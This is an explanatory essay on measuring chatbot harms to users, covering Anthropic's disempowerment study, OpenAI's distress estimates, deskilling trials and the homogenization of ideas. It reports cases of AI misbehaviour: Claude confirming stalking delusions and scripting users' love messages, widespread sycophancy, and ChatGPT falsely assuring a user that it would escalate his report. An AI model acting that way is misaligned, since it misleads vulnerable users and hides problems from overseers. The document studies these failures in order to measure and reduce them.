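The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations on the consumer version of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those that had little to do with the subject, such as requests to fix a program. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, for instance by asking for dangerous material or trying to break Claude's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model should not empower people to pursue harmful aims.

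A misuse investigation would keep the malicious conversations and discard most of the rest. But some users are both malicious and harmed by the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that his neighbours are plotting against him, and he then asks how to hurt them. The filter that removes malicious conversations might discard his just when his distorted beliefs have become most dangerous, although it was instructed to keep doubtful cases.

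About 7% of the conversations, or 110,233, passed the filter. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three forms of distortion. For reality distortion, leaving a minor factual error uncorrected would be mild and confirming a delusion would be severe. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. If it rated the potential for harm at least moderate, Opus looked for signs that the harm had happened. Clio then clustered descriptions of the behaviour.

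| Form | Severe potential | Actual distortion detected | Evidence needed to count as actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | The user states a new or stronger false belief, or acts on one |
| Value judgement | About 1 in 2,100 | None | The user adopts a value from the AI and later disowns it |
| Action | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | The user acts on the AI's influence and regrets it |

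Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each form. The rates of actual distortion can't be compared across forms, because the last two, unlike the first, require the user to express regret. Actual action distortion can also be slightly more common than severe potential for action distortion, because Opus checked moderate cases for actual harm too.

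In one cluster of severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised stalking, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it scripted people's romantic messages, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Some who sent these messages later wrote that "it wasn't me". Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, and it seldom invented facts outright. People usually asked for the verdict or the script and accepted it with little resistance.

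About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall rate can therefore be low even when the rate is much higher among people who use the product for personal advice.

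### How far to trust a rate of 0.076%

If people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot each day, a rate of 0.076% means that 76,000 of them have severe potential for reality distortion. At the detected rates of actual harm, someone would adopt or act on a false belief in 48,000 conversations and regret an action in 18,000. One person might account for several of these conversations. All three figures assume that the rates on Claude.ai in one December week hold for other products.

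The classifier's errors could change these numbers a great deal. To validate it, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level for 74% of the ratings and came within one level for 96%. This is fairly good agreement on a subject where two people might well differ. But the sample deliberately included many severe cases, so it cannot show how often the classifier finds severe distortion where there is none.

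That matters because severe cases are so rare. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, or about 1% of the 110,233 that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated just 1% of those conversations as severe, its mistakes could account for the whole figure. Even if it made no such mistake in the 50 test conversations, its error rate could still be up to about 6%, by the rule of three.

The severe cases are probably not all false alarms. Most of the classifier's errors were between neighbouring levels, so many conversations it wrongly called severe would still be moderate. The clusters also describe behaviour that most readers would find alarming. But the true rate could easily be half or double the published one. In a separate test, the filter also removed about 12% of the moderate and severe cases, which lowers the estimate. The classifiers for actual harm were validated even less, because the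 researchers had only a handful of real examples to refine them on.

Some errors were easy to see. For example, the authority classifier was supposed to find people who submitted to Claude's authority, but it also flagged people who made Claude call *them* "Master".

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence of safety

Claude.ai users can give a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 563,612 such conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. About 80% of all ratings were positive. For all three forms of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of positive ratings than average.

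One likely reason is that people rate a conversation before they know its consequences. Someone who asks whether their ex is a narcissist and hears a confident yes gets a clear answer and some sympathy. If the answer was wrong, they may find out months later or never. Ratings fell below average when people said they regretted an action, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. This makes sense because anyone who recognised the belief as false would no longer hold it.

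The study cannot show that people preferred the distortion itself, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern is a serious problem for any developer that uses dissatisfaction to find harm. Suppose 85% of disempowering conversations got a thumbs up, compared with 80% of all rated conversations. A reviewer who read only thumbs-down conversations would then find disempowering ones a quarter less often than a reviewer who sampled all rated conversations at random.

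Ratings can also influence future models. Developers use people's choices between answers to train a preference model, which predicts what people will like and helps to reward a new model during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. Training with this model would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have solved it.

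Complaints are no more dependable. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it through ChatGPT, which falsely assured him that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. A count of complaints would have missed the month in which Brooks believed ChatGPT, and might also have missed his complaint. But Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so a classifier could have detected the problem while it was happening.

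### OpenAI's estimates of distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI has searched its traffic for people in difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates for October of that year:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
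| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of them is 560,000 people. Each of the other two rates comes to 1.2 million, though some people belong to more than one group. The share of users is several times the share of messages because someone in crisis may reveal it in only a few of the messages they send that week, so these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's rates per conversation.

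OpenAI warns that errors are hard to avoid with such rare events. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of the users who show no signs of psychosis or mania, most of the 0.07% would be false alarms. In its announcement, OpenAI does not give its detectors' error rates and says the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The first two estimates also don't measure harm from ChatGPT. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and many of these users may have been unwell before they started using it. Emotional attachment is more closely tied to the product, but it might leave a lonely person better or worse off.

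Logs provide better evidence about how ChatGPT responds to such people. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations with signs of psychosis or mania and by about 80% in those with signs of emotional reliance. The logs contain the answers being judged, so this estimate doesn't require knowing about the rest of the person's life. Judging the answers is still difficult, and clinicians who rated such answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

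OpenAI has since changed its safeguards more than its public estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but gave no new figures for how many users were in distress. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes short notes that carry information about a serious risk from one conversation to the next. In tests designed to be difficult, these changes improved safe responses across conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes show that a developer can connect a person's conversations when it considers the danger serious enough. But OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for emotional reliance, which is more likely to develop gradually.

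### What single conversations leave out

For privacy reasons, Anthropic analyzed each conversation in its study separately, so it could not tell if the same person had asked Claude about a message to a boyfriend on 50 different days.

A chatbot's influence on a user can also change while its answers stay the same. Suppose that five in every 100 pieces of its advice are bad, and that a new user checks them all with a friend and catches four of the five. After a year the user trusts the chatbot and stops checking, so none of the five are caught. The advice is no worse than before, and the friend's checks never appeared in the transcript. A theoretical paper, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), similarly concludes that a system's influence grows as its user stops second-guessing it, so a launch check of how much harm a single answer can do measures something that later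 use will change.

Some harms are outside the study's definition. Under its instructions, completing a student's homework is generally not action distortion unless the topic involves values, so Opus would probably have rated each of the student's 200 evenings of solved problems as "none". It might have detected dependence if the student had written "I can't do this without you", but a student who only pastes in the next problem gives no such sign.

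Sharma and colleagues say their rates of actual harm are probably too low, since many people will never return to report regret. But false alarms would inflate the published rates, so the true rates could also be lower.

The study also had no control group. A person who already believed in a conspiracy might have become more convinced anyway by talking to friends or reading a forum, and someone who regrets a message that Claude drafted might have written a worse one alone. If a user blames Claude for an action, that is some evidence that Claude contributed to it, but it doesn't show how much difference Claude made.

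The lack of a stable comparison is a particular problem for the study's historical trend. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase continued over several months, which a new model alone would not easily explain.

The people who leave ratings, and the subjects of the conversations they rate, may also have changed. Suppose users rate 100 conversations in one month, of which 50 are about programming errors and four are disempowering. If better models halve the number of ratings about errors, the same four conversations make up 5.3% of the remaining 75, up from 4%. A change in the mix of subjects cannot fully explain the trend, because the rates also rose within high-risk subjects such as relationships. But people may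 have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that the models were becoming more harmful, though it is a good reason to keep measuring.

### Judging another person's values

A company may seem presumptuous if it decides from a chat whether someone's choices are authentically their own. A person with dyslexia might send Claude's draft word for word because it finally says what they mean. A religious person might value obedience above independent judgement. In each case, a classifier detects that someone is handing over a personal decision, and may treat this as a risk even though it expresses the person's values.

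The way the classifiers were developed gives some support to this objection. To decide where to put the boundaries between severity levels, Claude questioned a researcher about examples until the researcher's view seemed clear. Someone from another culture, or even another family, might have put them elsewhere.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study by Google's Jigsaw unit and others, examined the lives of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users consistently associated long-term use with gains in their own agency, which often mattered more to them than doubts about accuracy. This is a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of harm. But someone who gains confidence from a false belief will also feel more capable, so this evidence cannot show that the feeling is justified.

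The objection does not apply equally to all three forms of distortion. A classifier can check the claim that 5G masts cause Covid against scientific evidence, whatever the user's values. It cannot determine whether a user's husband is a narcissist, but it can detect that Claude had no basis for being certain. Value judgements are harder to assess because there may be no independent standard. Sharma and colleagues count value and action distortion as actual only if the user regrets what happened. This respects the user's judgement, but the classifier cannot find people who have changed so thoroughly that they feel no regret.

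A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by judging the model's conduct. In a follow-up study, Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. A classifier checked the conversations in which people wanted personal guidance for sycophancy, looking, for example, at whether Claude would push back and whether its praise was proportionate. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic used the findings in training, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships.

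This approach doesn't require knowing what the user truly values, though it still depends on a view of how a good adviser behaves. It also provides weaker evidence of harm, since many people can hear flattery and ignore it. Anthropic kept only conversations from different users, which stopped heavy users from dominating the results but also removed the repeated visits that would show growing reliance.

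How paternalistic a classifier is depends largely on what the developer does with it. Using one to count flattery across a million conversations takes no choice away from users. The charge of paternalism would be much stronger if Claude refused to write a love letter because a classifier had flagged it as something the sender should write unaided. Claude could instead ask whether the person wants its opinion or would rather think aloud, and the person could still ask for the letter. The study's grading instructions count asking this question as a way of resisting distortion.

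## Dependence and loss of skill over time

The disempowerment study rated conversations for signs of reliance on Claude, but no transcript shows whether a person who has Claude write every message could still write one alone. Researchers need to know this to tell whether someone is dependent on an AI system.

Almost everybody does worse without a useful tool, so a drop in performance without it shows only that the tool is useful. To establish dependence, researchers have to compare how well a person manages without the tool with how well they would have managed if they had kept doing the work themselves.

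### What counts as dependence

Suppose three couriers follow satellite navigation on every trip. The first learned the city years ago and can still cross it from memory, so they use navigation often without depending on it. The second started last year, never learned the streets and gets lost whenever the phone dies. A year of reading maps would have prevented that, so the second courier is dependent, even though they never had the skill to begin with. The third also gets lost without the phone, but has such a poor sense of direction that a year of reading maps would have taught them nothing, so relying on the phone did them no harm.

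Dependence can still be worthwhile. If the second courier saves an hour a week by delegating navigation and loses an hour a year to flat batteries, delegating is sensible. An ambulance driver might decide otherwise. None of these drivers can steer by the stars, but that loss is harmless because without a phone they would use road signs.

Dependence in this sense is different from emotional attachment. Someone who is upset at losing a chatbot can still work and see friends as well as ever. An accountant can be unable to finish a tax return without a model they feel nothing for, and OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment among its users does not cover that kind of dependence.

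A doctor who reads scans with AI help is a harder case, because the same person can be dependent and do better work. Suppose the doctor would find 85 of every 100 tumours after a career without AI. With AI the doctor finds 90, but only 79 when it is off. The doctor is dependent, since 79 is less than 85, yet patients as a group still gain as long as the AI is off for fewer than about 45% of scans. However, some of the 90 are tumours that the AI misses and the doctor spots. If the doctor gets worse at spotting them, the number found with AI can fall too, even if the AI is always on.

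### Why learning and losing skill look alike in the logs

The navigation company would have the same record of trips for all three couriers. Chatbot logs have a similar gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that they contain the task, the exchange and the finished work, but not what the person could do alone before or afterwards. The logs are also skewed towards skilled work. In Anthropic's public data, Fan found average AI exposure of 12% to 13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that require little preparation. The logs also do not record which users are still learning, although learners have the most to lose from skipping practice.

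Fan also cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations. About 47% were direct requests, in which the student asked for something and got it with little discussion. Students might do this to avoid learning, or to get a worked example to study after closing the chat.

An experiment on programmers suggests that AI use that builds skill can look much like use that doesn't. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), developers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with an AI assistant, and then all took a quiz without it. Four participants let the assistant write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions about it, and they averaged 86%. Anthropic, which ran the study, describes the two approaches as nearly the same apart from those questions. Six people are far too few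 to establish that the questions made the difference. Even if they did, an analyst who had the usage logs but not the quiz scores would not have known to look for them.

### Taking the tool away

Two research designs can supply the missing fact, and they work best together. In a withdrawal test, people use the AI for a while and then work without it, so the researcher can see their unaided performance. In a randomised trial, the researcher randomly assigns people to use the AI or not, or to use different versions of it, and then follows the groups, ideally for weeks. Since the groups start out alike on average, a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the assignment.

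Randomised trials and withdrawal tests can each mislead on their own. A randomised trial that tests people only while they are using the AI measures how good the AI is, not whether they have lost skill. If a withdrawal test has no control group, a drop in scores could come from lost skill, a harder test or tired participants. Randomisation also covers only what the researchers assign. If participants choose whether to ask for hints or answers, those who ask for hints may do better later because they were better students to begin with.

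### Students and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which randomised nearly 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and the version with hints raised them by 127%, so both would have looked successful on practice scores alone. In a later exam without AI, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the version with hints showed no detectable loss.

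According to a summary of the study under its earlier title, *Generative AI can harm learning*, students appear to have used GPT-4 as a "crutch". The second group showed no loss, which is encouraging, but the trial could have missed a small one. The trial also covered only one school subject and used a model that is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes for students to catch but can explain better, so the effect today could be larger or smaller.

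Shen and Tamkin's trial had 52 participants, most of them junior software engineers. They had 35 minutes for the tasks and took the quiz immediately afterwards. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill. The researchers also encouraged everyone to work as fast as possible, which gave the AI group a reason to hand the work to the AI.

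*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of online experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

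Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that experiment. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person who could not do fractions could reach three with the AI's help. The rule therefore removed weak participants mainly from the control group. In the second experiment, they first screened everyone with an unaided test, which left 585 people. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

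The better experiment therefore supports a modest effect. Participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had practiced more, and some of the participants who had help may have lost interest when they lost access to it, especially since their pay did not depend on their answers.

Other trials have found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 students under supervision. One study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to an AI assistant added about a quarter of that amount. A smaller gain remained a week later. The students with AI broke the rules more often on the first test, which might account for some of the initial gain. According to Fan's summary, the students who benefited were mainly those who asked for explanations, while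 those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses, measuring learning mostly with supervised exams on paper. It compared how much results had changed from earlier years in classes with and without the tools. With the tools, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile, though the confidence interval runs from the 52nd to the 72nd. This is good evidence that AI can help people learn skills they can still use without it. The trial did not cover students who use a general chatbot to get through their homework.

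A randomised trial in a course on mathematical proofs, reported in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), found neither harm nor benefit to exam scores from an AI support system. Homework scores rose by about 2.6 points among the 75 students who got the system early. On a midterm taken without AI, they averaged 70.0, compared with 71.5 for the 78 students who did not have it yet. With groups of this size, the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction.

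Fan argues that the effect of AI on people's skills depends on who does the thinking. In one trial that Fan reviews, 968 adults practised empathic conversation while an AI evaluated their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. Fan's explanation fits most of the results, but researchers have rarely tested it directly. Of the experiments in Fan's review, only three randomised the kind of help people got, and none randomised how much of the work people did themselves. Many studies in the field are also too small. In a review of 56 studies that Fan cites, only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

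### Doctors before and after AI

Most of these trials concern skills that people were still learning, but colonoscopy provides evidence about a skill that doctors had practised for decades. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

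Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

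This is a withdrawal test in real medical practice, with an outcome that matters to patients. But no comparable group of doctors went without the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the result. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review by a Stanford gastroenterologist, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

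The examinations with AI add to the doubt, because in the second period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% without AI in the autumn. If the tool helps and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may help less than earlier trials implied, because the doctors working without it in those trials may already have lost some skill. Or the winter patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the reason for the examination, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

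Much of the fall also came from a few doctors. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start fell furthest, which would also happen if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Still, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of lost clinical skill in any other study.

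*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Norwegian study, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

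Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

However, the Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop of about 5 percentage points, close to the Polish figure. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but those doctors may also have improved with time.

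### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of the psychological effects. In it, 981 adults agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, which is longer than most of the experiments on learning lasted. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which here means distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

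Differences between the assigned groups were small, with estimated effects all about 0.1 or smaller on scales of four or five points. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people with text. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less emotional dependence. The adjustment for amount of use is questionable because the assigned chatbot affected how long people talked, which was 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text.

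People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this only partly solves the problem, since someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The study first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any earlier change.

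Every group in the trial had a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season might explain both. The trial is therefore better evidence about which chatbot to offer than about whether to use one. It also did not test how well people coped once the chatbot was gone. Research on companion apps is mixed too. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that link heavy use to loneliness, studies in which chatbots reduced it, and one that found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health.

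### Small losses across a large population

Small losses can add up across many people, as with the fund fees. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made a similar argument about disease in the 1980s. Many heart attacks, for example, happen to people whose blood pressure is only slightly raised, because they far outnumber people with very high blood pressure. A small shift in everyone's risk can therefore prevent or cause more illness than a large change among the few at greatest risk.

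The same arithmetic applies to skills. Suppose scores on a test follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and anyone below 70 counts as impaired. About 2.3% of people would then be impaired. If everyone lost 1.5 points, the share would rise to about 2.9%. No trial has shown that AI causes such a loss, but a loss of that size among 100 million users would leave about 600,000 more people impaired.

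| Change | Average change | Share below 70 | Difference among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3% | None |
| Everyone loses 1.5 points | −1.5 | 2.9% | About 600,000 more |
| One user in ten, chosen at random, loses 15 points | −1.5 | 3.6% | About 1.4 million more |
| Everyone gains 1.5 points | +1.5 | 1.8% | About 490,000 fewer |

Hardly anyone would notice a change of 1.5 points, since a person's score can easily move by several points from one day to the next, but people would be much more likely to notice a loss of 15. The average change is the same in the second and third rows, though the third has more than twice as many additional impaired people. Researchers therefore need to report how the changes are spread across people, not only the average. By the same reasoning, the small benefit from a good AI tutor in the last row is worth having.

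The number of people who fall below 70, here 600,000, matters more if something real depends on that threshold, such as passing a licensing exam or being able to manage one's own medicines. If 70 is just a label, one can fairly object that the number is an artefact of the cut-off. Each of these people started between 70 and 71.5 and lost the same 1.5 points as everybody else, so on this view nobody's life has changed much.

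Trials of the usual size would miss such a change. A loss of 1.5 points is a tenth of a standard deviation, and a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting the rise from 2.3% to 2.9% directly would take about 11,000 in each group. None of the trials of individual learners above is large enough for either. If a trial with 300 people per group finds no significant effect, the loss in the example could therefore still have occurred.

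### From minutes to years

One cannot estimate the effect of years of AI use by multiplying the result of a short trial. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, about 15 minutes of use lowered people's performance by 0.2 standard deviations. At that rate, a student who gets homework solutions on 200 evenings would lose 40 standard deviations, which is absurd. The loss must level off somewhere, but a short trial cannot show where.

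The effect on skill might also fade. The benefit in Contractor and Reyes's trial was smaller after a week, and the Norwegian doctors did no worse after their tool was gone. But Fan describes a trial with 120 students in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Skills also build on one another, so a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. A pupil who fails one exam, however, may start to study differently and make up the loss.

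Researchers could learn more from trials that withdraw an AI tool if they repeated the unaided test a week and a month later, and gave people a chance to relearn. A doctor who is just out of the habit might recover in days, while a courier who never learned the city would need months to learn it.

Long trials are also difficult because the product changes before they end. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4, Fang and colleagues GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues GPT-5. By the end of a five-year trial of any of these models, few people would still be using it. The findings might still apply to newer models if the harm comes from missed practice, since those models also make it easy to skip practice. They would be less useful if the effect depends on how a particular model explains things or how warmly it talks.

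### When nobody is left to compare with

Trials also need a control group that does not use AI, and people who don't use it are getting harder to find. Suppose a school gives an AI tutor to half its pupils, and 90% of that half use AI, but so do 50% of the other half. The groups then differ in use by only 40 percentage points. If using AI lowered each user's test score by ten points, the groups' average scores would differ by only four.

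In the Polish study, the AI tool seems to help if one compares examinations with and without it during the same months. But it seems to do harm if one compares those examinations with ones from before the doctors had ever used it. Earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy may have the same problem, but Zhou replies that one would have to check in each trial whether the doctors working without AI had used it before.

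Researchers could instead ask some regular AI users to stop for a month and compare them with others who continue. This would measure how quickly people recover their skills, but not how skilled they would have been if they had never started, because a month without AI would not make up for a year of missed practice.

Randomising people to different versions of a product is easier, but it doesn't compare using AI with using none. Several companies offer learning modes meant to give hints more than answers, but as of mid-2026 Fan had found no published evaluation of what students learned from any of them.

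Researchers can also compare tasks instead of people. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) does this with millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Students could easily hand some of the problems to a chatbot but not others. According to Fan's summary, they spent less time on the problems that AI could solve, and their retention scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones.

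Few other explanations fit that pattern. Worse teaching, for example, should not have raised the unsupervised scores. But the method measures only the difference between the two kinds of problem. If students who relied on AI also became worse at the problems it could not solve, the comparison would miss that part of the loss. Each new model can also solve more of the problems that the researchers need for comparison.

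## Homogenization of ideas and writing across users

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of ideas, judgements or writing across a population. Following one student for years would not reveal it, because the student could keep every skill and still hand in much the same essay as thousands of other people.

People use the word for four different things, and often cite evidence for one as if it supported another:

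- Repetition by one model: a model gives similar answers whenever people ask it for the same thing.
- Similarity across models: different models, including those from different companies, give similar answers.
- Similarity in people's work: people who use the models write or design similar things.
- Narrowing in society: a community comes to hold a smaller range of beliefs or to study a smaller range of questions.

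Each of these can happen without the others. A model might suggest the same plot to everybody without affecting novelists who use it only to check their spelling. A thousand people can send nearly identical thank-you letters and still disagree about politics as much as ever. The range of ideas in a society can also narrow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new school curriculum.

### Why users can gain while the group loses

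Suppose 100 architecture students each design a park as coursework, and the city will build the best design. Without AI, their marks average 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and their ideas are independent. The best design then typically gets about 75. With AI, the average rises to 55 and the standard deviation stays the same, but the students produce only five distinct designs. The best one typically gets about 67.

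The students are right to use the AI, since anyone who gave it up would expect to lose five marks, but the city gets a worse park. If the city needed 100 parks and planned to build every design, it would do better with AI, at least until people noticed that the parks repeated the same five designs. The harm therefore depends on whether a group has to choose from its members' ideas or uses them all.

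Convergence on a correct answer, such as the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, is harmless. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in model outputs, accordingly treats variety as a goal mainly in work such as brainstorming and creative writing. Convergence is harder to judge on questions that nobody has answered yet, because a group that agrees early may stop looking.

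### Measuring variety

The easiest measure is the average similarity between texts. Software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Clio uses for its summaries, and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair. This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. A researcher can calculate it for thousands of texts, but it combines similarity in topic, style and ideas, so an average of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with.

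Two other measures start by sorting the texts into distinct ideas. The first is the chance that two randomly chosen people have the same idea, which is Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is idea *i*'s share of the total. The second is the effective number of ideas, e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy. Entropy is higher when it is harder to guess which idea a person will have, and e^H is the number of equally common ideas that would be just as hard to guess.

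Suppose ten ideas are equally common at first, and then one grows to 55% while the other nine shrink to 5% each. The chance of a match becomes 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325. The entropy becomes about 1.68, and e^1.68 is about 5.3.

| | Ten equally common ideas | One at 55%, nine at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 10 | 10 |
| Effective number of ideas | 10 | 5.3 |
| Chance that two people match | 10% | 32.5% |

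A count of ideas would not change, because somebody still has each of the ten ideas. The effective number falls by almost half, and the chance of a match more than triples. These two measures change by different amounts because the chance of a match depends mostly on the most common idea, while the effective number gives more weight to rare ones.

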